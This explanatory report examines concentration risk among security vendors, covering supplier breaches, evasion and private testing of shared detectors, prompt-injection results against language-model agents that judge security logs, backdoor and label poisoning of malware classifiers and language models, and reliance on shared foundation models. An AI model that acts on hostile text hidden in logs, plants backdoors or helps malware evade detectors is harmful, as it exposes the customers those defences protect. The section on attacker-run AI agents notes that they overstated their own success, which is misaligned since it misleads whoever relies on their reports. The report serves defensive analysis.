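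The Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and that the intrusion was preventable. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, so the theft partly reflects Microsoft's own mistakes. Microsoft is also confident that the intruders used the key only for Exchange Online, which means they did not take over Defender.

### Security vendors that shared a sales chatbot

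The same attack can also hit rival security vendors through a shared supplier. In August 2025 this happened through Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales. Drift used tokens instead of passwords to connect to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records.

The Record's *Salesloft* reports that a hacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, from March to June 2025. The hacker later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. The thefts from Salesforce ran from at least 8 to 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Cloudflare first heard of the breach on 23 August, according to Computing's *Cloudflare and Zscaler hit in latest Salesloft Drift supply chain attack*.

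The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the attack might have affected. In September, another article in The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed that they were affected. Unlike the gap at SolarWinds, this one may be little evidence of the attackers' restraint. Companies may not have finished checking or may have chosen not to disclose what they found, and Cloudflare described itself as one of hundreds of targets.

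CRN's *5 Cybersecurity Vendors Impacted In Salesloft Drift Breach* lists Tanium, Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare and SpyCloud. Some of these companies compete, so a customer might have bought from two of them to spread its risk. Its records could still have been stolen from both in the same fortnight, through a sales tool it had never used.

The thieves took business records but did not gain control of the vendors' products. Cloudflare says that none of its services or infrastructure was compromised. The main danger came from passwords and other credentials in the records, which the thieves searched for. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data, replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. If the thieves had used working credentials before anyone replaced them, they could have gone on to attack the vendors' customers.

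Okta, which sells login security, used the same supplier but blocked an attempt to use this route. It had restricted which internet addresses could connect to its Salesforce account, one of several measures it introduced after its own breaches in 2022 and 2023.

A security tool can be the shared supplier. In March 2026 attackers published altered versions of LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects other software to language models. LiteLLM's developers said they believed the attack was linked to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner they used when building their software. Such scanners often run on systems that hold the credentials for publishing new versions, so an attacker who controls the scanner may be able to steal those credentials. Trivy looks for known flaws in software and doesn't monitor endpoints, but it has a weakness similar to an endpoint sensor's, because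 developers give it access to make themselves safer.

### Who noticed, and how late

The time to discovery in this table runs from the first known misuse of customers' systems or data:

| Case | Customers reached | Customers exploited | Time to discovery | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Fewer than 18,000 | Fewer than 100 | About nine months | FireEye, a customer |
| Microsoft email, 2023 | Almost any Exchange Online account | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | About one month | The State Department, a customer |
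| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | More than 700 possibly affected | 22 confirmed by September | At most 12 days | Unclear |

The month for Microsoft is a minimum, because its standard logs went back only 30 days and the thefts may have begun earlier.

In both the SolarWinds and Microsoft cases, a customer found the intruder before the vendor did. These cases may make that seem more common than it is, because a vendor that catches an intruder on the first day has much less to report, and Congress is unlikely to hold hearings about it.

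The alerts that led to both discoveries also looked fairly harmless. Employees often register new phones, and Big Yellow Taxi had raised false alarms before. In both cases, people decided to investigate further. An AI agent that had learned to close such alerts because most are harmless might have closed both.

If many customers rely on the same agent, one such mistake could greatly reduce the chance that anyone discovers the attack. In the earlier example, 100 exploited customers each had an independent 1% chance of discovering the attack, so there was a 63% chance that at least one of them would. If all 100 used one agent that made the same judgement everywhere, the chance would be only 1%. A large vendor could raise that chance by comparing its customers' alerts, since the same odd event at 100 companies is more suspicious than at one. But an intruder inside the vendor may control the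 systems that make the comparison.

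## Evading one detection model used by many customers

An attacker can evade detection at many of a vendor's customers without breaking into the vendor. Because the customers share the vendor's detection model, a malicious file that evades it at one customer will probably evade it at the others until the vendor corrects the model. In 2019, for example, security researchers found a single method that made Cylance's machine-learning model classify many known malicious files as harmless.

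### Testing malware in private

An attacker who tests malware on a real target may raise an alarm with every failed attempt. With a copy of the target's security product, the attacker can test repeatedly on their own computer and attack only when a version evades detection.

SentinelOne's *Top Tier Target* describes how criminals get such copies. Some buy or rent access to a customer's account, or log in with stolen passwords. The ransomware group Nitrogen poses as a genuine company and buys official licences, usually through small resellers that do little to check their customers. Other criminals offer a service that tests a buyer's malware against several products. Leaked messages showed that another group, Black Basta, had tested against SentinelOne, CrowdStrike, Carbon Black and Palo Alto Networks before launching attacks.

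Vendors make it harder for attackers to test malware against their products. According to Lawfare, they try to block sales to criminals, which makes the product harder to buy. SentinelOne also watches for unusual use of its console and revokes access, which cuts a leaked sensor off from the rest of its service. The attacker can then test only against the detectors on the laptop. Detectors in the vendor's cloud are harder to test against in secret because each attempt may give the vendor a record of the file.

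AI has made this testing faster. In May 2026 Sophos found an attacker using about a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network to write malware and test it against several vendors' products, including Sophos's own and CrowdStrike's. According to Sophos's *AI Security 2026* (2026), the agents developed more than 70 evasion techniques and did weeks of work in days. The agents reported near-universal success in their notes, but Sophos's analysts thought the evidence didn't fully support this.

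The same attacker later deployed ransomware and stole data. Yet Sophos' press release *AI Is Compressing Cyberattack Timelines and Targeting Ungoverned AI Identities* (2026) says the discovery let the company defeat the attacks before they reached the wild. Both statements could be true if, for example, the later victims used other vendors' products.

### How many customers one evasion reaches

A simple model gives the number of victims before the vendor fixes its detector:

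victims = customers covered × share attacked per day × days to fix

If a vendor has 10,000 customers, attackers hit 0.1% of them a day, and the vendor takes five days to release a fix, there are 50 victims. At the same attack rate, a vendor with 1,000 customers has 5 victims if its fix also takes five days, but 30 if it takes 30 days.

A small vendor may well take longer to correct its detector after an evasion. Suppose, as in the earlier example of new malware, that a vendor recognises an evasion only after ten of its customers have been hit and then needs four days to correct the detector. A large vendor with ten victims a day finishes on day five, while a small vendor with one victim a day finishes on day 14.

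| Vendor | Days to fix | Victims | Risk to each customer | Victims if attackers beat ten such vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 customers | 5 | 50 | 0.5% | not applicable |
| 1,000 customers, equally fast | 5 | 5 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 1,000 customers, slower to notice | 14 | 14 | 1.4% | 140 |
| 1,000 customers, very slow | 30 | 30 | 3% | 300 |

Centralisation exposes more customers to the same blind spot, but it also means that one repair protects them all. If small vendors repair blind spots as fast as the large one, dividing the market among them can only reduce the number of victims. If they need 30 days, dividing the market helps only when the attacker evades just one of the ten, because evading two already produces 60 victims, no fewer than with the large vendor. A vendor's size matters to an individual customer only if it affects how quickly the vendor repairs blind spots.

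An attack rate of 0.1% a day is plausible. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's threat hunters followed leads at more than 80 victims in the first four days of attacks on React2Shell, the flaw that prompted Cloudflare's change in December 2025. That is about 20 a day, or 0.09% of the 23,019 subscription customers CrowdStrike had in early 2023. But React2Shell was a flaw in web software rather than a way to evade a detector, and CrowdStrike probably has more customers now.

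The attack rate is also unlikely to stay constant. According to SiliconANGLE, CrowdStrike found that attackers began using a newly published method of exploiting a flaw within 48 hours in 88% of cases in the first half of 2026. If an evasion spreads similarly among criminals and the attack rate doubles each day from 0.1%, the large vendor would have 310 victims in five days instead of 50.

### Different thresholds for different users

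A vendor can make its customers less alike by varying how much suspicious activity triggers an alarm, without building a second detector. In *Impact of IT Monoculture on Behavioral End Host Intrusion Detection*, Barman, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2009) measured the effect of this inside one large company. They recorded network traffic from 350 Windows computers over five weeks in early 2007 and counted six kinds of activity, such as new connections, in each 15-minute period. A computer raised an alarm when a count exceeded its threshold.

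In one arrangement, all the computers shared a threshold that only the busiest 1% of periods across the company had exceeded. In another, each computer had its own threshold, based on the busiest 1% of that user's periods. These personal thresholds ranged from about 50 connections to 7,000 for one type of traffic. Heavy users push a shared threshold up, so malware on a light user's computer can send a lot of traffic without triggering an alarm.

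Barman and colleagues then added simulated attacks to the recorded traffic. When an attack added more than about 100 connections per period, roughly 70% of computers with the shared threshold raised an alarm, compared with over 90% of those with personal thresholds. Personal thresholds also reduced false alarms across the company from 1,594 to 892 a week. An attacker who had studied each user's habits could still hide some traffic, but typically only a third as much as under the shared threshold.

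Sorting users into eight groups and setting one threshold per group worked almost as well as setting 350 separate thresholds. This matters because the IT staff who were asked disliked managing hundreds of settings but were more open to managing a few.

The results were less clear for traffic from Storm, a real network of hijacked computers. With the shared threshold, most computers had a detection rate of around 50%. With personal thresholds, most had rates between 30% and 70%, although false alarms were much more even across users.

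The study supports varying one detector's settings across customers, but it isn't evidence for using several vendors. Varied settings would make an attacker's private tests less reliable, because buying the product wouldn't reveal which threshold each customer uses. They would help much less against a file that the model scores as almost certainly harmless, since it would pass under any practical threshold.

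### How classifiers do on files that others missed

File classifiers can do well on ordinary malware and much worse on malware that has already evaded other products. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files over 64 weeks. They trained a classifier on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the last 12. It caught 94.48% of the malicious files while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones.

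They also collected 6,315 malicious files that no product detected at first on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. The classifier scored 0.57 at separating these from harmless files, where 1 is a perfect score. It scored 0.90 at separating the same harmless files from malware whose families were absent from its training data. Unfamiliar malware was therefore harder to detect, but novelty alone doesn't explain the much lower score on the files that other products had missed.

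Joyce and colleagues chose those files because they were hard to detect, so the test doesn't measure how often malware evades detection. They also used a basic classifier that they hadn't tuned. But it had trouble with the same files as the commercial products, which suggests that separately built detectors may share some weaknesses.

### Language models that read hostile text

An attacker can mislead a language-model agent with text as well as with code. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested this by giving artificial security logs to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its 48 tests covered every combination of four kinds of hostile text, four ways of setting up the model and three tasks. Each test used 120 malicious logs containing hostile text and 80 harmless logs without it. On average, the hostile text succeeded 26.6% of the time when the model had no defences and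 11.8% of the time with the best defence.

The results behind these averages vary widely. In the log-labelling task, two kinds of hostile text never worked, but the most effective kind made the model label 68% of malicious logs as harmless. The defence that worked best on average reduced this to 33%, but a simpler one reduced it to 15%.

Summaries were the weakest point, where one kind of text succeeded 96% of the time without defences and 38% with the best overall defence. In the undefended test, the model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but never explicitly labelled it harmless. A vendor that checked only for wrong verdicts would have missed nearly all of these failures.

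GPT-4o-mini is weak at judging alerts even without hostile text. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), it correctly judged 75% of 100 alerts, half of them real. GPT-5 judged 98% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 96%. The results in Pandey and Bhujang may therefore overstate the risk for a vendor that uses a better model.

A more capable model isn't necessarily much harder to mislead. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested agents on legal work and found that hostile text succeeded against GPT-5.2 66.2% of the time, against GPT-5.4 58.1%, and against Claude Opus 4.6 only 9.5%. A vendor's choice of one model for all its customers could therefore greatly raise or lower the risk to all of them.

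Models also aren't reliably more resistant to hostile text when the work concerns security. In *INFUSE* (2026), which covers 40 tasks, hostile text succeeded in 19.6% of attempts on average, but in 49.1% and 36.5% on two security tasks.

These tests used research set-ups, and vendors' products may separate hostile text from instructions more effectively. But average success rates could understate what a patient attacker can do. Pandey and Bhujang ran GPT-4o-mini on its least random setting, so success probably depended more on the text and the log than on luck. An attacker with private access to an agent could test attacks on it first, then use only those that worked. If the agent is equally consistent at other customers, an average success rate of 12% offers those customers little protection.

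Attackers have begun trying to evade AI-based detection. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware prototype containing text meant to persuade an AI model to clear it, but the text failed against some of the models tested. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes spyware containing text apparently meant to disrupt AI analysis. That trick could work on a system that relied mainly on a language model, but older methods, including behavioural rules, could still detect the spyware.

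### Do several layers solve the problem?

Vendors reply that beating one model isn't enough, because their products have several layers, monitor behaviour and can be retrained quickly. Sophos argues that attackers who use AI still have to get into a network, move between machines and copy data out, all of which defenders can observe. A file that fools a classifier may therefore still be detected once it runs.

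*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) provides some of the best public evidence on layered detection. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built a detector with three layers, modelled on commercial products. The first layer looks for signatures, which are patterns from known malware. The second is a file classifier, and the third is a model that judges how a program behaves in a simulated version of Windows. They then attacked the detector with altered versions of 700 malicious files.

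Signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them but only about 25% when the attacker did, so the share of attacks that reached the other two layers tripled. Vendors often store signatures on customers' machines, so an attacker who obtains the product may be able to extract them.

The behavioural layer helped only when Ponte and colleagues trained it on all their data. In a second version, they trained it on 3,373 reports of program behaviour instead of 67,611. This version still caught about 96% of ordinary malware with about 1% false alarms, but under attack its behavioural layer stopped almost nothing that had got past the first two layers. A customer who looked only at ordinary test scores would miss this weakness.

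The most robust version took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as the others. A vendor that processes millions of files has good reason to choose a faster but less robust design, which would leave its customers with the same weakness.

These results support the vendors' claim that layers help, but not the assumption that each layer fails independently. Commercial products may do better, because vendors have more data and can watch programs run on real machines. But Ponte and colleagues expect their figures to overstate the protection, since none of their attacks targeted the behavioural layer directly.

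There is less public evidence that vendors retrain their models quickly enough. Antivirus products eventually detected all 6,315 difficult files in *EMBER2024*, but Joyce and colleagues selected only files that several products flagged in a later scan. The data therefore don't show how long vendors typically take to fix a model, or whether large vendors are faster.

Releasing a fix quickly also leaves less time to test it. In the exposure model, a staged rollout that delays the large vendor's fix by one day adds ten victims if the attack rate is constant. That delay may be justified if it prevents a faulty detection model from blocking harmless programs at all 10,000 customers. But if attacks double every day, waiting for a sixth day adds another 320 victims.

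## Poisoning the data a shared detector learns from

When a detector misses an attack, the vendor can add the missed files to its training data and train a new model. But attackers can contribute to that data too. If they corrupt enough of it, they can create a new weakness in the model that the vendor then sends to all its customers.

Researchers have poisoned many malware classifiers in experiments. There is less evidence of poisoning in working products, and the clearest case caused false alarms rather than missed attacks. In March 2013 attackers tricked Microsoft's automated systems into treating harmless printer software as malware.

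### How an outsider's file reaches the training data

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, describe how security vendors typically train a classifier:

1. The vendor acquires a large number of files, many of them from public platforms such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file.
2. The platform labels each file as malicious or harmless by running several antivirus products on it.
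3. The vendor may add a smaller set of files that its own staff have checked, then trains a new model.
4. The vendor sends the model to its customers, where it judges new files.

Vendors rely on outsiders because they need tens or hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless files are especially hard to collect, since many companies write their own programs and popular software exists in many versions.

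Customers' machines are another source of training data. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes a spam filter made by Kaspersky, a Russian security vendor. If a customer agrees, the filter sends Kaspersky the technical headers of each email along with its verdict. That verdict becomes the label for training the next model, so no person has to read the email. Anyone who can email these customers can therefore add examples to the training data.

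Attackers can also fake signs of popularity. *Protecting the Protector* (Parikh, 2018), a presentation about Defender, mentions artificial traffic designed to quickly give a digital certificate a good reputation.

Vendors can check the data at several points:

| Stage | What an outsider can do | Possible checks |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Upload files or send emails to customers | Limit the share from any one source and remove near-copies |
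| Labelling | Alter files so that antivirus products mislabel them | Run doubtful files in isolation or have a person examine them |
| Release | Nothing directly | Compare the new model with the old one and test it on files with known answers |

People can examine only a small part of the data a detector learns from. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) models a vendor that uses a second program, alongside its malware classifier, to find files unlike those in the original training data. In most of its experiments, staff examine the 500 most unusual files from a month's collection of about 4,000 or 6,000. An attacker then has to mislead both programs. The paper reports cases where an attack that worked on the classifier did not work well on the second program.

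### Three aims of poisoning

An attacker may want the detector to miss a single malicious file, or any file that carries a particular hidden mark. Researchers call the second kind of attack a backdoor, because the attacker can add the mark to any new malware to get it past the detector.

An attacker may instead want to make the detector worse in general, which seems harder to do and easier to notice. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) poisoned up to a fifth of a classifier's training data. The classifier's score on ordinary files, where 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.996 to 0.989 at worst. If the score fell much further, any vendor that tests its models should notice.

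The third aim is to make the detector flag harmless software. A criminal could do this to damage a software company or to make customers distrust their security vendor. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues similarly poisoned a spam filter so that it blocked legitimate emails, including specific messages they had chosen.

Customers soon complain if a detector wrongly removes their printer software, but they may never know that it has missed an attack. Known cases of poisoning therefore likely overrepresent false alarms relative to missed attacks.

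### Experiments on malware classifiers

Severi and colleagues tested backdoors on a public collection of 600,000 training files, half malicious and half harmless. They added a hidden mark to 6,000 harmless files, 1% of the total, so that the classifier would learn to treat the mark as a sign of harmless software. The attack didn't require the ability to change any labels.

In the most successful version of the attack, the poisoned classifier detected less than 3% of malware carrying the mark, all of which it had detected before it was poisoned. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1%. But this version let the attacker alter any of the 2,351 features the classifier used. When Severi and colleagues limited the changes to the 17 features that they could alter in real Windows programs, the same type of classifier still detected 56% to 83% of marked malware, depending on the mark's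 design.

The experiments also showed a trade-off between strength and secrecy. When the mark was one of the stronger ones, a program that looks for unusual data found all 6,000 poisoned files. Removing them, along with about 11,000 ordinary harmless files, raised detection of marked malware to 99%. When the mark was designed to blend in, the same program found only 204 of the 6,000, but the classifier still caught 83% of the malware carrying that mark.

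Wrong labels can make poisoning much more effective. Košťál and Jureček altered real malware to evade one classifier, then added some of it to another classifier's training data. With no added files, 26.1% of the altered malware got past the second classifier. When altered malware labelled as harmless made up 0.5% of the training data, 92.8% got past. The second classifier's score on ordinary files was 0.996 in both cases.

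Detection improved when Košťál and Jureček labelled the added files correctly, and it generally improved when only a tenth of the labels were wrong. A vendor can therefore benefit from attackers' files if it labels most of them correctly. The researchers caution that many files in this collection were similar, and the classifier did poorly on malware from elsewhere, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial products.

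In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how an attacker might cause files to be mislabeled. They made small changes to files so that antivirus products misclassified them but a classifier would still treat them as similar to the originals. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless files as targets and added 100 altered copies of each to the training data, or 3.7% of the total.

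Eight classifiers trained on this poisoned data misjudged an average of 92% of the 60 original target files, missing malware and flagging harmless software. Their average score on ordinary files barely changed. The best of six defences still left 82% of the targets misjudged. With only five copies of each target, the classifiers misjudged 56% of the targets.

These results came from a labelling service that the researchers had built from 13 antivirus products. They also tested altered files on VirusTotal, which uses about 70 products. The number of products flagging the harmless files rose from none to 26 on average, and the number flagging the malware fell from 52 to 29. People who build training sets commonly treat a file as malicious if about ten products flag it, so they could easily mislabel the harmless files but would usually still label the malware correctly. This suggests that an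 attacker who uses public labels to poison a detector could cause false alarms more easily than missed attacks.

Yang, Wang and colleagues assumed that the altered files would enter the training data. A vendor might reject them, particularly because a filter for near-copies is designed to find sets like these 100 similar copies of one file.

### Kaspersky's test of its own filter

Kaspersky ran one of the few published poisoning tests on a commercial vendor's own model, trying to make its spam filter quarantine genuine emails from one chosen company. It added fake spam resembling the company's emails to the training data, and the filter became strongly biased against the company once the fakes exceeded 5% of that data. With 100 million training emails, an attacker would have to send more than 5 million fakes, which Kaspersky thought its monitoring would probably notice.

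A backdoor needed far fewer fake emails. Kaspersky gave them a mark linked to the date it would release the model, and making them 0.1% of the training data was enough for the filter to treat the company's emails as suspicious on that day. In a training set of 100 million emails, that would still be 100,000 fake emails.

The filter's usual test scores didn't reveal either attack. Kaspersky then developed a better way to compare old and new models, which detected most of the poisoning but found nothing when the mark was set to take effect a year later. Like the hidden code at SolarWinds, a delayed backdoor would get through a staged rollout.

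### What 250 documents did to language models

The large language models behind newer security agents learn from far more data than a spam filter does, but poisoning them may not take far more bad examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that the number needed stays nearly constant as the training data grows.

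Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text that taught the model to write gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250, for models of every size. For the largest models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

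Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they further trained existing models on smaller sets of examples. They taught a model to answer harmful requests if a certain phrase was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This kind of further training is closer to how a security vendor might adapt a model for its own use.

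But the study didn't test any security detectors, and its results may not carry over to them. Writing gibberish after a fixed phrase is simple to learn. Teaching an agent to close alerts about one group of attackers while investigating everything else properly could need more examples. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors from initial training would survive the safety training that developers usually do afterwards, and in one experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

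File classifiers are different again because they learn from lists of measurements rather than text. The malware experiments varied the amount of poisoned data but didn't systematically vary the amount of clean data, so they can't show whether a fixed number of poisoned files would be enough to corrupt a vendor's detector trained on hundreds of millions of clean ones.

An agent may also learn without retraining. Microsoft's email agent saves customers' corrections, so a wrong correction could mislead it immediately. The error would probably affect only that customer unless Microsoft shared the lessons among customers.

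### Why pooling data cuts both ways

The risk from concentration depends heavily on whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training files or a fixed number. Suppose one market has a single large vendor that trains on 100 million files and protects 10,000 customers, while another has ten small vendors that each train on 10 million files and protect 1,000 customers.

| Poison needed | One large vendor | Each small vendor |
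|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the files | 100,000 files to reach 10,000 customers | 10,000 files to reach 1,000 customers |
| 250 files | 250 files to reach 10,000 customers | 250 files to reach 1,000 customers |

If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, the large vendor's bigger dataset gives it some protection. Someone who can plant only 10,000 files could poison the small vendor's detector but not the large vendor's. If 250 files are enough regardless of the dataset's size, the large vendor is the better target, because the same effort reaches ten times as many customers.

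Splitting the market helps only if the small vendors collect different files. If all ten take the same 250 poisoned files from a public platform, the attacker reaches all 10,000 customers with no more effort than it would take with one large vendor. If the attack needs to poison 0.1% of a vendor's data, the small vendors could be worse off, because the same 10,000 files would poison all ten, while poisoning the large vendor would require 100,000. Vendors that copy one another's labels would add to this problem.

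A large vendor also has more data to check. If its staff examined 10,000 files chosen at random from 100 million, they would have a 2.5% chance of picking at least one of 250 poisoned files. Staff at a small vendor examining 10,000 of its 10 million files would have a 22% chance. The large vendor could match this with ten times as many staff, which it can probably afford. But staff at either vendor might not recognise a poisoned file, since the ones Severi and colleagues used were harmless programs with correct labels.

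A large vendor, however, can often tell that a program has run on thousands of customers' machines for years without causing trouble, which is good evidence that a new "malicious" label is wrong. Microsoft presumably had such evidence in 2013, yet its automated systems still made the mistake.

### The false alarms of 2013

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson program and a small file utility as malware. Jia and Batchelder report in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that this affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected the detections within eight hours. When it investigated, it found that someone had poisoned its systems the day before with hundreds of crafted files.

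Reuters later reported that the printer software was flagged after someone put malicious code into a copy of a legitimate file. Microsoft's system classified the altered copy as malicious and also flagged the genuine file because it looked so similar. Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's malware research, needed about six hours to work this out.

The attackers corrupted the data an automated detector relied on, and the resulting error reached many customers. The case may not be poisoned machine learning in the strict sense, because it is unclear whether a trained model was involved.

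The attacks were continuing that October, when Batchelder and Jia (2013) told other vendors in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* that Microsoft was receiving thousands of crafted files and suspicious telemetry records every month. They warned that the attackers were exploiting the way vendors shared samples.

Antivirus vendors other than Microsoft were also targets. AVG said it had received waves of bad samples about four times a year for roughly four years, until early 2013. Avast found many altered network drivers. Kaspersky said that in November 2012 an unknown party had tricked it into flagging files from the Chinese internet company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. According to Kaspersky Lab (2015), leading vendors met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks.

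### The allegation against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees had accused Kaspersky itself of carrying out such attacks. They said the company had tricked rivals into flagging harmless files for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They also said its co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies he thought were copying its work. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets.

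Kaspersky denied the allegations but acknowledged a public experiment in 2010, which it said was meant to expose vendors that copied others' detections without examining the files. According to Reuters, the company told VirusTotal that ten harmless files were malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other security companies had flagged them too.

The experiment shows that Kaspersky understood the weakness, but not that it secretly exploited it. Its Russian rival Dr.Web had run a similar test. Dr.Web's chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that it wasn't clear to him that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone. Avast's chief operating officer had earlier suspected malware writers.

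The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case. Several companies confirmed that someone had attacked them, but the public evidence doesn't establish who was responsible.

### Attempts to poison other systems

Attackers have tried to poison Gmail's spam filter, a trained model that a very large number of people use every day. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) wrote that spammers regularly reported large amounts of spam as legitimate to mislead the filter. His team at Google counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but the count doesn't show whether any succeeded.

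PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* reproduces a record from MITRE. McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to many nearly identical samples that someone had uploaded to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. Such uploads could distort a model trained on the platform's files, but this is weaker evidence than the Microsoft case because McAfee noticed the uploads rather than a detector's mistake.

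By 2015, security executives were telling Reuters that false alarms had become much less of a problem, partly because vendors had stopped trusting one another's verdicts so readily. This suggests that detectors had become less likely to block harmless software that customers would miss. It is weak evidence of protection against backdoors, because a vendor could release a backdoored model, see normal test scores and receive no complaints.

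## The AI suppliers behind competing security vendors

Two competing security vendors can have separate sensors, clouds and training data and still send their alerts to the same foundation model. If that model becomes unavailable, a customer that buys from both may lose both vendors' AI agents at once. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer within hours. No public report identifies a security product that stopped working as a result, but most large security vendors now use models from Anthropic, OpenAI or both.

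### How one model can fail several products

The model behind a vendor's AI agent often runs on the AI supplier's servers, or on those of a cloud company that resells it, such as Amazon. If rival vendors use the same model, it can fail them all in four ways:

- Outage: the model's servers stop responding. Pentera, which sells security testing software, reports that Anthropic's Claude had an outage of about ten hours in April 2026 and several shorter ones in the following weeks.
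- Withdrawal: the supplier removes the model. Pentera says suppliers routinely retire old versions after six to twelve months, but a government order can remove a new one overnight.
- Changed behaviour: the supplier alters the model or its safeguards, and the same alert gets a different verdict. The product stays up, so nobody may notice.
- Shared flaw: the model misjudges the same attack in every product, or an attacker finds text that misleads it and uses that text against all of them.

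Competing products can also share the software that connects them to models, such as LiteLLM, which attackers altered in March 2026.

Pentera describes a hypothetical buyer who picks five security vendors for resilience and finds that four of them use the same foundation model. Pentera has a commercial reason to warn about this, since it urges buyers to choose products that can swap models, and it doesn't say how many real vendors share a model. But public evidence suggests that the example is realistic.

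### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was available to anyone and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received an export-control directive on 12 June to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

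Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's other models kept running.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and later reported that every model it had tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that roughly 100 security leaders also demanded the order's reversal. The order had the same practical effect on companies that relied on Fable 5 whether or not it was justified.

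Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) counts more than 100 companies and federal agencies among them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer.

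When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests now went to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the returned model worse because it restricted coding more and refused even basic biology questions.

A change like this could cause particular trouble for a security agent, because much of what it reads is malware and exploit code. Anthropic announced the change and notified users when it blocked a request, so a vendor could have retested its product. Without such notice, a vendor may learn of a change only after its product returns a series of strange verdicts.

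Timing may explain the lack of reports that security products failed during the suspension. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Anthropic suspended it, and the security products that Anthropic had promoted in April and May used its Opus models, which remained available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that tools built on Fable 5 might be interrupted but did not name any. On 17 June, during the suspension, SentinelOne was promoting its investigation agent, Purple AI, as a combination of Claude, OpenAI's GPT and its own models.

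This is only weak evidence that every product kept working normally. If an agent had switched to an older model and performed worse for two weeks, its vendor would have had little reason to disclose it. An order that covered Opus would probably have caused much more disruption.

### Which vendors use which models

Vendors rarely publish a full list of the models they use. SentinelOne comes closest, naming three model families behind Purple AI. Its list of outside companies that process customer data includes Anthropic and Amazon Web Services as hosts of language models. That list is better evidence than advertising because customers may rely on it to meet their own legal duties.

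Microsoft says it builds security models for Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security teams, on top of OpenAI's models. CrowdStrike said in April 2026 that it was already using OpenAI's models across its Falcon platform, according to Security MEA's *CrowdStrike Selected for OpenAI’s Trusted Access for Cyber Program*.

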